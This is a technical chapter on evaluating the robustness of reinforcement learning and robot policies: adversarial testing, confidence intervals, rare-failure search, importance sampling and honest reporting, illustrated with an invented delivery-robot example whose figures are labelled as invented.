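1. **Replay the old failures.** Rerun the delayed rollouts and every saved adversary, with new random seeds. If the robot still fails, the repair has not worked. If it succeeds, it may have learned to handle only those cases. Adversaries trained against other policies are worth running too. The last attacker in the nine-round series had never played the December 2023 version of KataGo, yet it won 36% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

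2. **Measure nominal success again.** The version of KataGo after nine rounds was still superhuman, but it lost 66% of its games to the original at 4,096 visits. The developers may accept such a loss, but they need to know about it.

3. **Train new adversaries from several starting points.** At least one should start from random weights, because an adversary that starts from an old attack tends to find variations on it. In the Go experiments, the two-stone gift came from an early adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. Others should start from old adversaries, because these often find a working attack sooner. None of these adversaries should have contributed to the repair.

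4. **Widen the attack.** If the repair dealt with constant delays, let the adversary vary them, then let it disturb the scanner as well, or control a person walking in the corridor. The person needs limits, such as never blocking the only route, or the adversary will learn to make delivery impossible. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem by studying games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

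5. **Check how the adversary wins.** While training the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues noticed that many games were running into the limit on the number of moves, where an unfinished position could count as a win. Once they scored such games as losses, the share that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%, and a larger penalty brought it to zero. For the robot, testers should watch the failed rollouts and try a reference policy against the same adversary.

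6. **Record what the attack cost.** The record should include the computing used by the new adversary and by anything it started from, as well as failed runs and the search for good settings. It should also give the attacker's access to the policy, its success rate at each strength of the policy, and the reason that training stopped. If no attack succeeds, the result is that the robot withstood that much effort from those methods.

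The testers will probably need much more computing than the developers. Over the nine rounds with KataGo, training the defences took 282 GPU-days and training the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In several rounds the researchers stopped training the adversary early to save computing, and some of the resulting weak adversaries made KataGo look more robust than it was. The versions from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the adversaries trained against them, but the final adversary beat all three.

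## Finding rare failures and deciding how many trials are enough

Adversarial testing can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure will happen. The simplest way to estimate that is Monte Carlo testing, in which the tester draws starting states and disturbances at random, with the frequencies expected in service, and counts the failures. This requires few assumptions and gives exact guarantees, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as failures become rarer. When failures are too rare to sample this way, the tester has to search for them and then correct the estimated failure rate for the bias the search introduces.

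### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that the delivery robot succeeds in 20 runs out of 20. If it fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{20}$. A robot that fails 5% of the time would achieve it in 36% of tests, so the record does not rule out a 5% failure rate. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, the tester sets the chance of $n$ straight successes equal to a small number $\delta$ and solves for $p$:

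$$(1-p)^n = \delta, \qquad p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so $\delta = 0.025$. With $n = 20$, $p = 16.8\%$ and the lower limit on the success rate is 83.2%. A tester who needs only the lower limit can use $\delta = 0.05$, which raises it to 86.1%, but must decide this before seeing the results.

Solving for $n$ gives the number of failure-free runs needed to show that the failure rate is below $p$:

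$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 runs. With the same $\delta$, the number of runs needed is close to $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

Good policies often fail such a test. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs on average passes only 74% of the time. Good policies are more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures, but the tester then needs a formula that works when the number of failures is above zero.

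### Intervals when some runs fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If the tester sees $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.025.$$

The lower limit is the value at which $k$ or more failures would have that probability. The robot succeeded in 98 of 100 nominal runs, which gives an interval of 93.0% to 99.8% for its success rate. It succeeded in 41 of 100 delayed runs, which gives an interval of 31.3% to 51.3%.

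The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, however few runs there are. The usual textbook approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, has no such guarantee. After 20 successes in 20 runs, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which would mean that the robot never fails.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the upper limit on the failure rate to decide whether a buyer should accept a reinforcement learning policy that the seller supplies as a sealed program. A run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The buyer accepts the policy only if the upper limit is 5% or less.

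They ran each policy 10,000 times under each set of conditions. On a simulated car task, a policy trained with a safety penalty failed in 4.60% of nominal runs. The upper limit on its failure rate was 5.10%, so it did not pass, although the observed rate was below the threshold. Another policy on that task, trained with PPO, always reached its goal but exceeded the safety budget in 19.5% of runs, which a test of task success alone would not have detected.

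Limits on average return can be much less informative. For one policy with an average return of 21.72, GS and colleagues calculated a lower limit of −278.27. They used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin of error is proportional to the range of possible returns. A margin of 300 points after 10,000 runs corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000 points. A narrower range, justified before the test, would have given a more useful limit from the same runs.

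### Comparing two policies

Testers can compare policies more precisely by running both from the same starting situations. Suppose that the original robot policy succeeds in 82 of 100 situations and the repaired one in 90. Whether the improvement could be due to chance depends on how the results match up:

| Outcome in the same situation | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 81 | 75 |
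| Only the repaired policy succeeds | 9 | 15 |
| Only the original policy succeeds | 1 | 7 |
| Both fail | 9 | 3 |

Only situations where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. If the policies were equally good, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. In case A, the ten disagreements split 9 to 1. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would have a probability of $22/1024$, or 2.1%, if the policies were equally good, so this is good evidence of an improvement. In case B, the split is 15 to 7, and the probability is 13%. The success rates are the same in both cases, so published averages often could not show whether a record on LIBERO was a real improvement.

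### Stopping early

A tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will accept too many bad policies. Suppose the test allows no failures in 299 runs. One failure occurs, so the tester adds 174 runs, because one failure in 473 would also rule out a 1% failure rate. Either rule alone accepts a policy with a failure rate of exactly 1% no more than 5% of the time, but a tester who can extend the test this way accepts it 7.6% of the time.

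Sequential tests allow repeated checking without this problem. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, compare two policies by keeping a running score for the evidence that the new one is better. The score $X$ starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it changes to

$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\right],$$

where each result $r$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much is staked on the next pair. The method may choose $\xi_n$ from earlier results but not from the pair that it is about to score. The tester stops and declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20.

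If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, no matter how the method sets its stakes. By Ville's inequality, the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. With a fixed stake of 0.5, each win for the new policy multiplies $X$ by 1.5, each loss halves it, and ties leave it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss bring $X$ to 25.6. Nine wins and one loss leave it at 19.2, just short of the threshold, although the same split was convincing in case A. This test requires somewhat stronger evidence because it lets the tester stop at any time.

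Stopping early can still save many runs. Snyder and colleagues reanalysed comparisons of robot-arm policies trained by imitation. The success-only figures come from STEP, a test that *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced for cases where the tester sets a maximum number of runs in advance.

| Comparison | Fixed number of runs | STEP, success or failure | New test, partial credit |
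|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Giving partial credit for completing part of a task provides more information from each run. But a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often, so a tester who cares about completed deliveries should not use the average partial-credit score as a substitute for the completion rate.

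The same study compared policies from standard reinforcement learning algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. The test needed 894 runs to compare PPO with DDPG, instead of a planned 14,000. On one task, it separated the two after eight runs each. Savings this large depend on large differences between the policies. When two other algorithms both earned the maximum reward on a pendulum task, the test was still inconclusive after 1,000 runs each.

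### Runs that are not independent

All these calculations assume that one run's result does not affect or predict another's. Repeating a few starting situations breaks that assumption. If the tester runs the robot five times from each of 20 positions, and outcomes from the same position have a correlation of $\rho$, the 100 runs are worth about

$$\frac{100}{1 + (5-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is 33 runs. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, $\rho$ is 1 and the repeats add nothing.

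Runs on real robots may not be independent, because batteries run down, wheels wear and a wet floor affects a whole afternoon's deliveries. Testers can reduce this problem by alternating between policies and randomising the order of runs. They can also treat each day or starting position as a single observation. In simulation, GS and colleagues reset everything and drew a new starting state and new disturbances for every run.

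That made their runs independent samples of one policy's behaviour. However, they trained only one policy per algorithm and task, with a single random seed. Ten thousand runs can measure that policy's failure rate accurately, but the tester needs several separately trained policies to estimate how often the same algorithm would produce a worse one.

### Testing many probes at once

Testing many probes makes false alarms likely. Suppose that a tester runs 22 independent probes, each with a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a loss of performance. If nothing is wrong with the policy, the chance of at least one false alarm is

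$$1 - 0.95^{22} = 0.68.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 22 probes, each has to meet a threshold of $0.05/22 = 0.0023$, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the probes are not independent. The stricter threshold makes small losses harder to detect, so the tester may need more runs per probe.

Whether a safety claim needs the correction depends on how the tester words it. If the tester will approve the robot only when every probe shows a failure rate below 1%, 299 failure-free runs per probe are enough, because the robot has at most a 5% chance of passing any probe where its true failure rate is 1% or more. If the tester instead publishes a list of whichever probes the robot passed, each extra probe adds another chance of a wrong entry. To be 95% confident in the whole list, the tester needs 606 failure-free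 runs per probe.

GS and colleagues make the second kind of claim, since they map the noise levels at which a policy is acceptable. They therefore apply the correction across each grid of nine noise settings. On one navigation task, their safety-trained policy passed when noise affected only its actions, but its failure rate was 48% when noise of up to 10% of the full range affected both its actions and observations.

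### Searching where failures are likely

Plain sampling becomes impractical for policies that rarely fail. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids trained by reinforcement learning to stand without falling. The median policy fell once in 110,000 runs. A tester would need more than 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall, which is more runs than training took.

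A search concentrates its runs on situations that are more likely to cause failure. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, applied this idea to agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes. The agents matched human performance on average. The researchers then optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents do badly, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal. Mazes that caused one agent to fail often caused others to fail, including some with very different network designs, so a tester can save these mazes as test cases for later policies.

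A search needs some signal to follow, and a policy that fails once in 110,000 runs provides very little. Uesato and colleagues got around this by learning from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy:

1. During training, they recorded each starting situation, the stage of training and whether the policy failed.
2. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the situation and the stage.
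3. To test the final policy, they drew many situations from the ordinary distribution and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. They repeated the third step until the policy failed.

| Task | Runs to a failure, plain sampling | Runs to a failure, guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

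The figures are medians over five policies per task. The saving in time was smaller, because the network took time to train. For the humanoid, the search found a failure 61 times faster than plain sampling, including training time.

Replaying the situations in which the policy failed during training is simpler and often works. For one humanoid, however, this method never found a failure, because the policy had learned to handle all of those situations but still failed in others. The prediction network can also direct testing to the wrong situations if the final policy fails for reasons that never affected the weaker versions.

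### Looking for the most likely failure

Adversaries that ignore likelihood will turn up failures that are easy to find but hardly matter, such as a crash that no driver could avoid because an oncoming car swerved at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) instead looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

In Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, a reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbance $x$ at each step and receives

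$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure,} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure,} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of the disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, once the agent can cause failures, it earns more reward by causing them with likelier disturbances.

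The result can differ from what an engineer would expect. Suppose that errors in the delivery robot's scanner are normally distributed and independent at each step. Compared with ten perfect readings, ten errors of one standard deviation each lower the log-density by 5, while a single error of four standard deviations among nine perfect readings lowers it by 8. The ten small errors are therefore about 20 times as likely as the single large one, so if both sequences cause a crash, AST should select the small errors.

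The method does not need access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent chooses the simulator's random seed at each step, so replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly. They used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that engineers derived from a mathematical model rather than trained by trial and error. Another version runs a new system alongside an old one and looks for likely events in which only the new one fails.

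*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than a tree search did, with less effort. However, *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) points out that an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. The measure $d$ usually prevents this, but a good measure is not always available. Koren and Kochenderfer, who wrote the 2020 paper, used an exploration algorithm called Go-Explore. It found collisions between a car and a pedestrian without such a measure, in scenarios where other reinforcement learning methods found none.

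AST tends to find variations on one failure. Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) is designed to find a representative range, using a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into new examples resembling its training data. DiFS generates sequences of disturbances, runs them in the simulator, keeps those that came closest to failure, retrains the model on them and repeats. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) tested DiFS on five problems with up to 1,200 variables, and the DiFS samples matched the true distribution of failures better than the comparison methods' samples did.

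In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34% of the samples from a diffusion model caused collisions. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the most dangerous samples. In one scenario, it produced far too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of others.

### Collisions in a commercial trucking system

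Most tests of these methods used simple research software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied AST and DiFS to a commercial self-driving truck's software in simulation. The truck's planner generates possible paths, chooses one using a hierarchy of rules and refines it by numerical optimisation. The planner was not trained by reinforcement learning, but the search methods treat it as a black box and would work the same way on a policy that was.

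In the test, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The error in the direction of the road has a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle.

| Method | Training runs | Test runs | Share ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% |
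| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | About 3% (nine collisions) |

The results are consistent with each other. Observing no collisions in 2,000 runs gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.15% on the collision rate under this model of the errors, and a search could still find collisions that are much rarer than that.

The table does not include the runs used to tune AST. Warner and colleagues first tried 15 combinations of settings, with 300 runs each. With most combinations, more than 90% of runs ended in collision, but when the learning rate was too high or too low, only 3% did.

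AST's collisions resembled one another, and the error sequences behind them were far less likely, on average, than those from DiFS. Some of AST's errors did not contribute to the collision. The truck hits the other vehicle when the position errors lean left, but AST's errors first leaned right. The likelihood comparison is rough because the totals also depend on how long each run lasted before the collision.

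DiFS found nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner.

The researchers did not measure the truck's real sensor errors. They chose the error model as an upper bound and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. That does not follow, because the model redraws the errors at every step, and a smaller error that persists across steps could do more harm. They also did not test whether the collisions would occur outside the simulator.

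### Turning failures found by search into a failure rate

AST made the truck collide in 94.6% of runs because it had learned to choose errors that cause collisions. That percentage measures how well the search finds collisions. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to give less weight to failures that the search made more likely.

Importance sampling does this with weights. The tester draws situations from a search distribution with density $q$ instead of the ordinary density $p$, and estimates the failure rate as

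$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. If the search makes a situation 1,000 times as common as in service, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of the estimate is then exactly the true rate, provided that $q$ is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

Suppose that a drone crashes only when a gust of wind exceeds 4, and that gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The true probability of a crash is about 0.00003, or one in 31,600 flights. If the tester instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, half of the flights crash, and the weight of each is

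$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{\,8-4x}.$$

A crash at a gust of 4 counts for 0.00034, and one at a gust of 5 counts for only 0.000006, because stronger gusts are much rarer in service. Flights that do not crash count for zero. The average over all flights is again 0.00003. With 1,000 flights, the standard error is about 7% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about seven million flights for the same precision.

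The method can underestimate the failure probability without warning if the search misses a kind of failure. Suppose the drone also crashes when a gust is below −4, so the true probability is 0.00006. A tester who samples around 4 will practically never draw such a gust. The estimate stays near 0.00003, half the true value, and the small standard error makes it look reliable. Drawing half the gusts from around −4 would fix this, but the tester would have to suspect that such failures exist. Mixing in some plain sampling helps with unsuspected failures, as long as they are not too rare.

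Estimating a failure rate takes many more runs than finding one failure. Uesato and colleagues used their predicted failure probability $f(x)$ to choose starting situations in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root gives the most precise estimate when chance also affects what happens after the start. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 750 runs for driving and 15,000 for the humanoid, compared with 11,000 and 510,000 for plain sampling. These are 14-fold and 34-fold reductions, while the reductions for finding a single failure were 198-fold and 3,100-fold.

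The estimates also helped the researchers choose between 50 versions of the humanoid policy saved during training. In plain sampling, 36 of the versions never failed, so that method could not rank them. Using the guided estimates, the researchers selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one they would be expected to choose with plain sampling.

Weights are harder to use when the search controls every step of a run, as in AST. The run's weight is then the product of its steps' weights, so small mismatches compound. If each of 200 steps is off by a factor of 1.05, the product is off by a factor of about 17,000. A handful of runs can then dominate the estimate. Warner and colleagues report the collisions they found but do not convert them into a collision rate.

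### Correcting an imperfect simulator

Even if testers estimate the failure rate in a simulator perfectly, the real robot's rate may be higher or lower, because the real robot may differ in how much it slips or how clearly it sees. Testers can measure the difference by repeating some of the simulated runs on the real robot.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated runs with a few matched pairs. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

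$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)}_{\text{correction from matched pairs}},$$

where $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ is the real result in the same situation. Suppose that the delivery robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further situations, it succeeds 46 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The correction is −12 percentage points, and the estimate is 78%.

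How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts individual runs. If the simulated and real results differ in only six of the 50 situations, the standard error is 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 for the real runs alone. If they differ in 14, ten one way and four the other, the correction is still −12 points but the standard error rises to 7.3, so the tester would do better to use the real runs alone.

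Badithela and colleagues tested robot-arm policies trained by imitation. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For another, the correlation was −0.05 on one set of starting positions, and simulation gave no benefit. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on its simulated benchmark correlate with results from real-world benchmarks. Good agreement between averages is not enough, though, because a simulator can rank policies correctly and still predict single runs badly.

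A few real trials cannot correct an estimate of a very rare failure. If the robot's simulated collision rate is one in 100,000, then 50 real runs will almost certainly contain no collision, whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in 1,000. Real trials are more useful for checking the parts of the simulator that the estimate relies on, such as braking distances and the size of scanner errors.

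Tests on the target system can show which simulated failures are real. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an easy-to-run simulator to predict which situations are dangerous and a limited number of tests on the target system to correct those predictions. After each batch of tests, it updates the predictions and picks new situations that look risky and differ from those already tested. On tasks that included a four-legged robot controlled by a reinforcement learning policy, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other methods did with the same number of target tests.

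*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) also reduces the number of real trials. It trains a network on a limited set of successes and failures to map conditions so that those with similar outcomes lie close together. A reinforcement learning agent then searches this map for likely failures without running the robot. RoboMD found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods based on vision-language models. A point on the map may not correspond to any physically possible scene, so the tester still has to confirm each predicted failure on the robot or in a simulator.

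## Reporting the results without overstating robustness

By this stage, the testers may have success rates for a dozen conditions, results from several adversaries and an estimate of how often a serious failure occurs. Most readers will see only a short summary, which can be accurate or misleading depending on which numbers the testers choose and how they word their claims.

### What to put in the report

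| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Success | The success criterion, and nominal success as a count with its interval |
| Probes | Every probe the testers ran, including those that the policy failed and those that the testers discarded |
| Summary | The worst probe beside the average, and the weight of each probe in the average |
| Budgets | The largest change that each probe or adversary could make, and when |
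| Attackers | Their number, type, access to the policy and computing time |
| Selection | How many policies, checkpoints (saved versions) and random seeds the developers tried, and how they chose among them |
| Training | Which probes, or milder versions of them, the policy met in training |
| Solvability | How well a reference did on each probe |
| Failures | What the policy did when it failed |
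| Gaps | Relevant conditions that nobody tested |

Many papers omit even the number of runs. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands, about half of which trained policies by reinforcement learning in simulation. Of the 89 that tested a real robot, 19 don't give the number of runs. Among papers that give a number for each condition, ten is the most common. Nine successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of 55.5% to 99.7%, so a policy with a reported 90% success rate could be mediocre or excellent.

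A success count is only as reliable as the criterion used to score the runs. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three members of their team watching a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two scored the run as a failure and one as a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designs the task write the criterion in advance and that someone else score the runs, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the wording.

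The report should also give the dates and starting conditions of the runs. In one study, a shirt-folding policy trained by imitation succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed in all eight runs from the same positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been 0.02%. Without matched starting positions, the researchers might have attributed the failures to harder starting positions.

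Descriptions of failures can distinguish policies with similar scores. In another of their tests, two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, and they succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. The first mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. A user might mind one fault much more than the other.

Releasing the code and the tested policy lets other people check what a paper reports. Abuelsamen found that in 8 of 63 papers with readable code, the code used a different training objective from the one described in the paper. When code is missing, checking takes much more work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written mainly for image classifiers, mentions a team that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as attacking them.

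### A complete report for an invented policy

Suppose the delivery robot's developers retrain its policy with delayed commands and scanner errors, and call the new version Courier. The testers set a pass mark of 90% for each probe. They run all the tests in simulation and compare Courier with reference policies that other developers trained for each condition. The figures here are invented.

| Condition | In training? | Courier's successes | 95% interval | Best reference |
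|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Yes | 486 of 500 | 95–98% | – |
| Commands 100 ms late | Yes | 194 of 200 | 94–99% | 197 of 200 |
| Commands 200 ms late | Yes | 190 of 200 | 91–98% | 195 of 200 |
| Commands 300 ms late | No | 178 of 200 | 84–93% | 192 of 200 |
| Scanner error up to 5 cm, new at each reading | Yes | 192 of 200 | 92–98% | 196 of 200 |
| Scanner error up to 5 cm, fixed for the whole run | No | 171 of 200 | 80–90% | 176 of 200 |
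| Dim corridor | No | 193 of 200 | 93–99% | 198 of 200 |
| Heavy parcel | No | 186 of 200 | 89–96% | 194 of 200 |
| Wet floor | No | 118 of 200 | 52–66% | 191 of 200 |
| Scanner off | No | 3 of 200 | 0–4% | 5 of 200 |

The rest of the report covers the other items:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Parcel at the right door within three minutes and without a collision |
| Average and worst | 88.9% over the first eight probes, or 79.2% with "scanner off" included. Apart from "scanner off", the worst probe is the wet floor, at 59.0% |
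| Solvability | Undecided at the 90% pass mark for the fixed scanner error and "scanner off", since no reference reached it |
| Selection | Five policies from five random seeds, final checkpoint of each. The testers chose the one with median nominal success on separate runs. The other four succeeded in 41% to 68% of wet-floor runs |
| Attackers | 60, using SA-RL and Robust SARSA, with full access to the policy and 1,900 CPU-hours. They could shift each scanner reading by up to 5 cm and delay each command by up to 300 ms |
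| Strongest attack | Courier succeeded in 94 of 200 fresh runs (40–54%). A reference policy trained against the same attacker succeeded in 172 |
| Rare failures | No contact with a person in 3,000 runs under a model of daytime foot traffic, so fewer than one contact per 1,000 deliveries, with 95% confidence |
| Certificate | In 91% of 50,000 recorded states, no scanner error of up to 1 cm can change a wheel speed by more than 0.05 m/s |
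| Failures | On wet floors, 61 of the 82 failures were skids into door frames. The rest were time-outs |
| Not tested | The real robot, delays above 300 ms, wet floors combined with delays, people who block the robot on purpose |

The last entry matters a lot because every result comes from a simulator. Abuelsamen cites one policy that succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 runs on a real arm.

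### How summary numbers mislead

Courier's developers could use the same results to write, "Courier is robust to sensor noise and control delays, retaining 99% of its success under perturbation." The 99% is correct, but it covers only the three probes that Courier met in training, where it succeeded in 96.0% of runs compared with a nominal 97.2%. It kept 87% of its nominal success across the five other probes that count towards the 88.9% average, 61% on wet floors, and 48% against the strongest attacker.

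Reporting the percentage of success retained also favours policies with low initial success rates. The earlier policy that fell from 50% to 45% kept 90% of its success. A policy that falls from 95% to 76% keeps only 80% and has a larger robustness gap (19 points against 5), but it succeeds in far more of the perturbed runs.

The weights in an average over probes can decide which policy ranks higher. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six published robot-arm policies on the suite by Fei and colleagues. They do not describe any of the six as trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three of them:

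| Policy | Camera | Robot | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70.6 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 94.9 | 93.7 | 84.4 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| FastWAM | 44.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GR00T-N1.7 has a higher average than FastWAM, but its worst result is lower. Each of the six categories counts for about 17% of the average. If changes to the robot counted for more than 26% and the other five categories shared the rest equally, FastWAM would have the higher average.

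Teams weight this suite differently. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) averages over all individual test cases, so categories with more cases count for more. Two papers could therefore report different averages for the same runs.

Results against several attackers raise a similar problem. Suppose that two attackers each defeat a policy from 30 of 100 starting situations, with no overlap. Each attacker alone leaves a success rate of 70%, but an adversary that chose the right attacker for each start would leave only 40%. Writing $S(x,a)$ for the success rate from start $x$ against attacker $a$, with $n$ starts,

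$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a S(x,a) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x S(x,a).$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left-hand side, which is closer to the true worst case. This is straightforward for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, but in control tasks, chance affects each run. If a policy fails in 10% of runs whatever the attacker does, and is run once against each of ten attackers from every start, it will succeed in all ten runs from only 35% of starts. Here too, the tester needs fresh runs after choosing the attacker for each start.

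Small error bars can also mislead. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 71.33% for $\pi_{0.5}$ in a test with reworded instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points over three runs. All three runs used the same 4,092 cases, so the deviation mostly measures how repeatable the simulator is. Even if the cases were an independent random sample, the standard error from sampling would be about 0.7 points, fourteen times as large. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the deviations as confidence intervals, but a reader who sees only "71.33 ± 0.05" in a table could easily do so.

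### Four kinds of claim

A report can make four kinds of claim about robustness, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It passed these probes | A fixed suite, with counts and intervals | Other strengths, combinations or kinds of change |
| It withstood these adaptive attacks | Attackers trained against this policy with its defences in place, and a record of the effort | A better attacker |
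| It fails less often than $p$ under this distribution | Enough random or correctly weighted runs | Different conditions in service, or an adversary |
| It is certified within this budget | A proof that covers every allowed disturbance | Larger or different disturbances, and states outside the proof |

No claim in the table implies all the others. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a billion, but an adversary might find it. They also note that certificates usually hold only for a specific set of inputs.

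Claims that a policy withstands attacks are the most likely to need revision later. According to *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), most proposed defences for image classifiers eventually failed against stronger attacks. The repaired Go programs also failed against stronger attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work a serious test involves. For each of thirteen published defences, the researchers read the paper and source code for possible weaknesses, then designed attacks for that particular defence. A report claiming that a policy withstood adaptive attacks should describe comparable effort.

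The developers' sentence about Courier could become any of the following:

| Kind of claim | Rewritten sentence |
|---|---|
| Probes | "In simulation, Courier made 178 of 200 deliveries with every command 300 ms late and 171 of 200 with a fixed scanner error of up to 5 cm, compared with 486 of 500 under nominal conditions." |
| Attacks | "The strongest of 60 attackers trained against Courier, with scanner errors of up to 5 cm and delays of up to 300 ms, cut its success rate to 47%." |
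| Failure rate | "Under a model of daytime foot traffic, Courier touches a person in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated deliveries, with 95% confidence." |
| Certificate | "In 91% of 50,000 recorded states, no scanner error of up to 1 cm can change a wheel speed by more than 0.05 m/s." |

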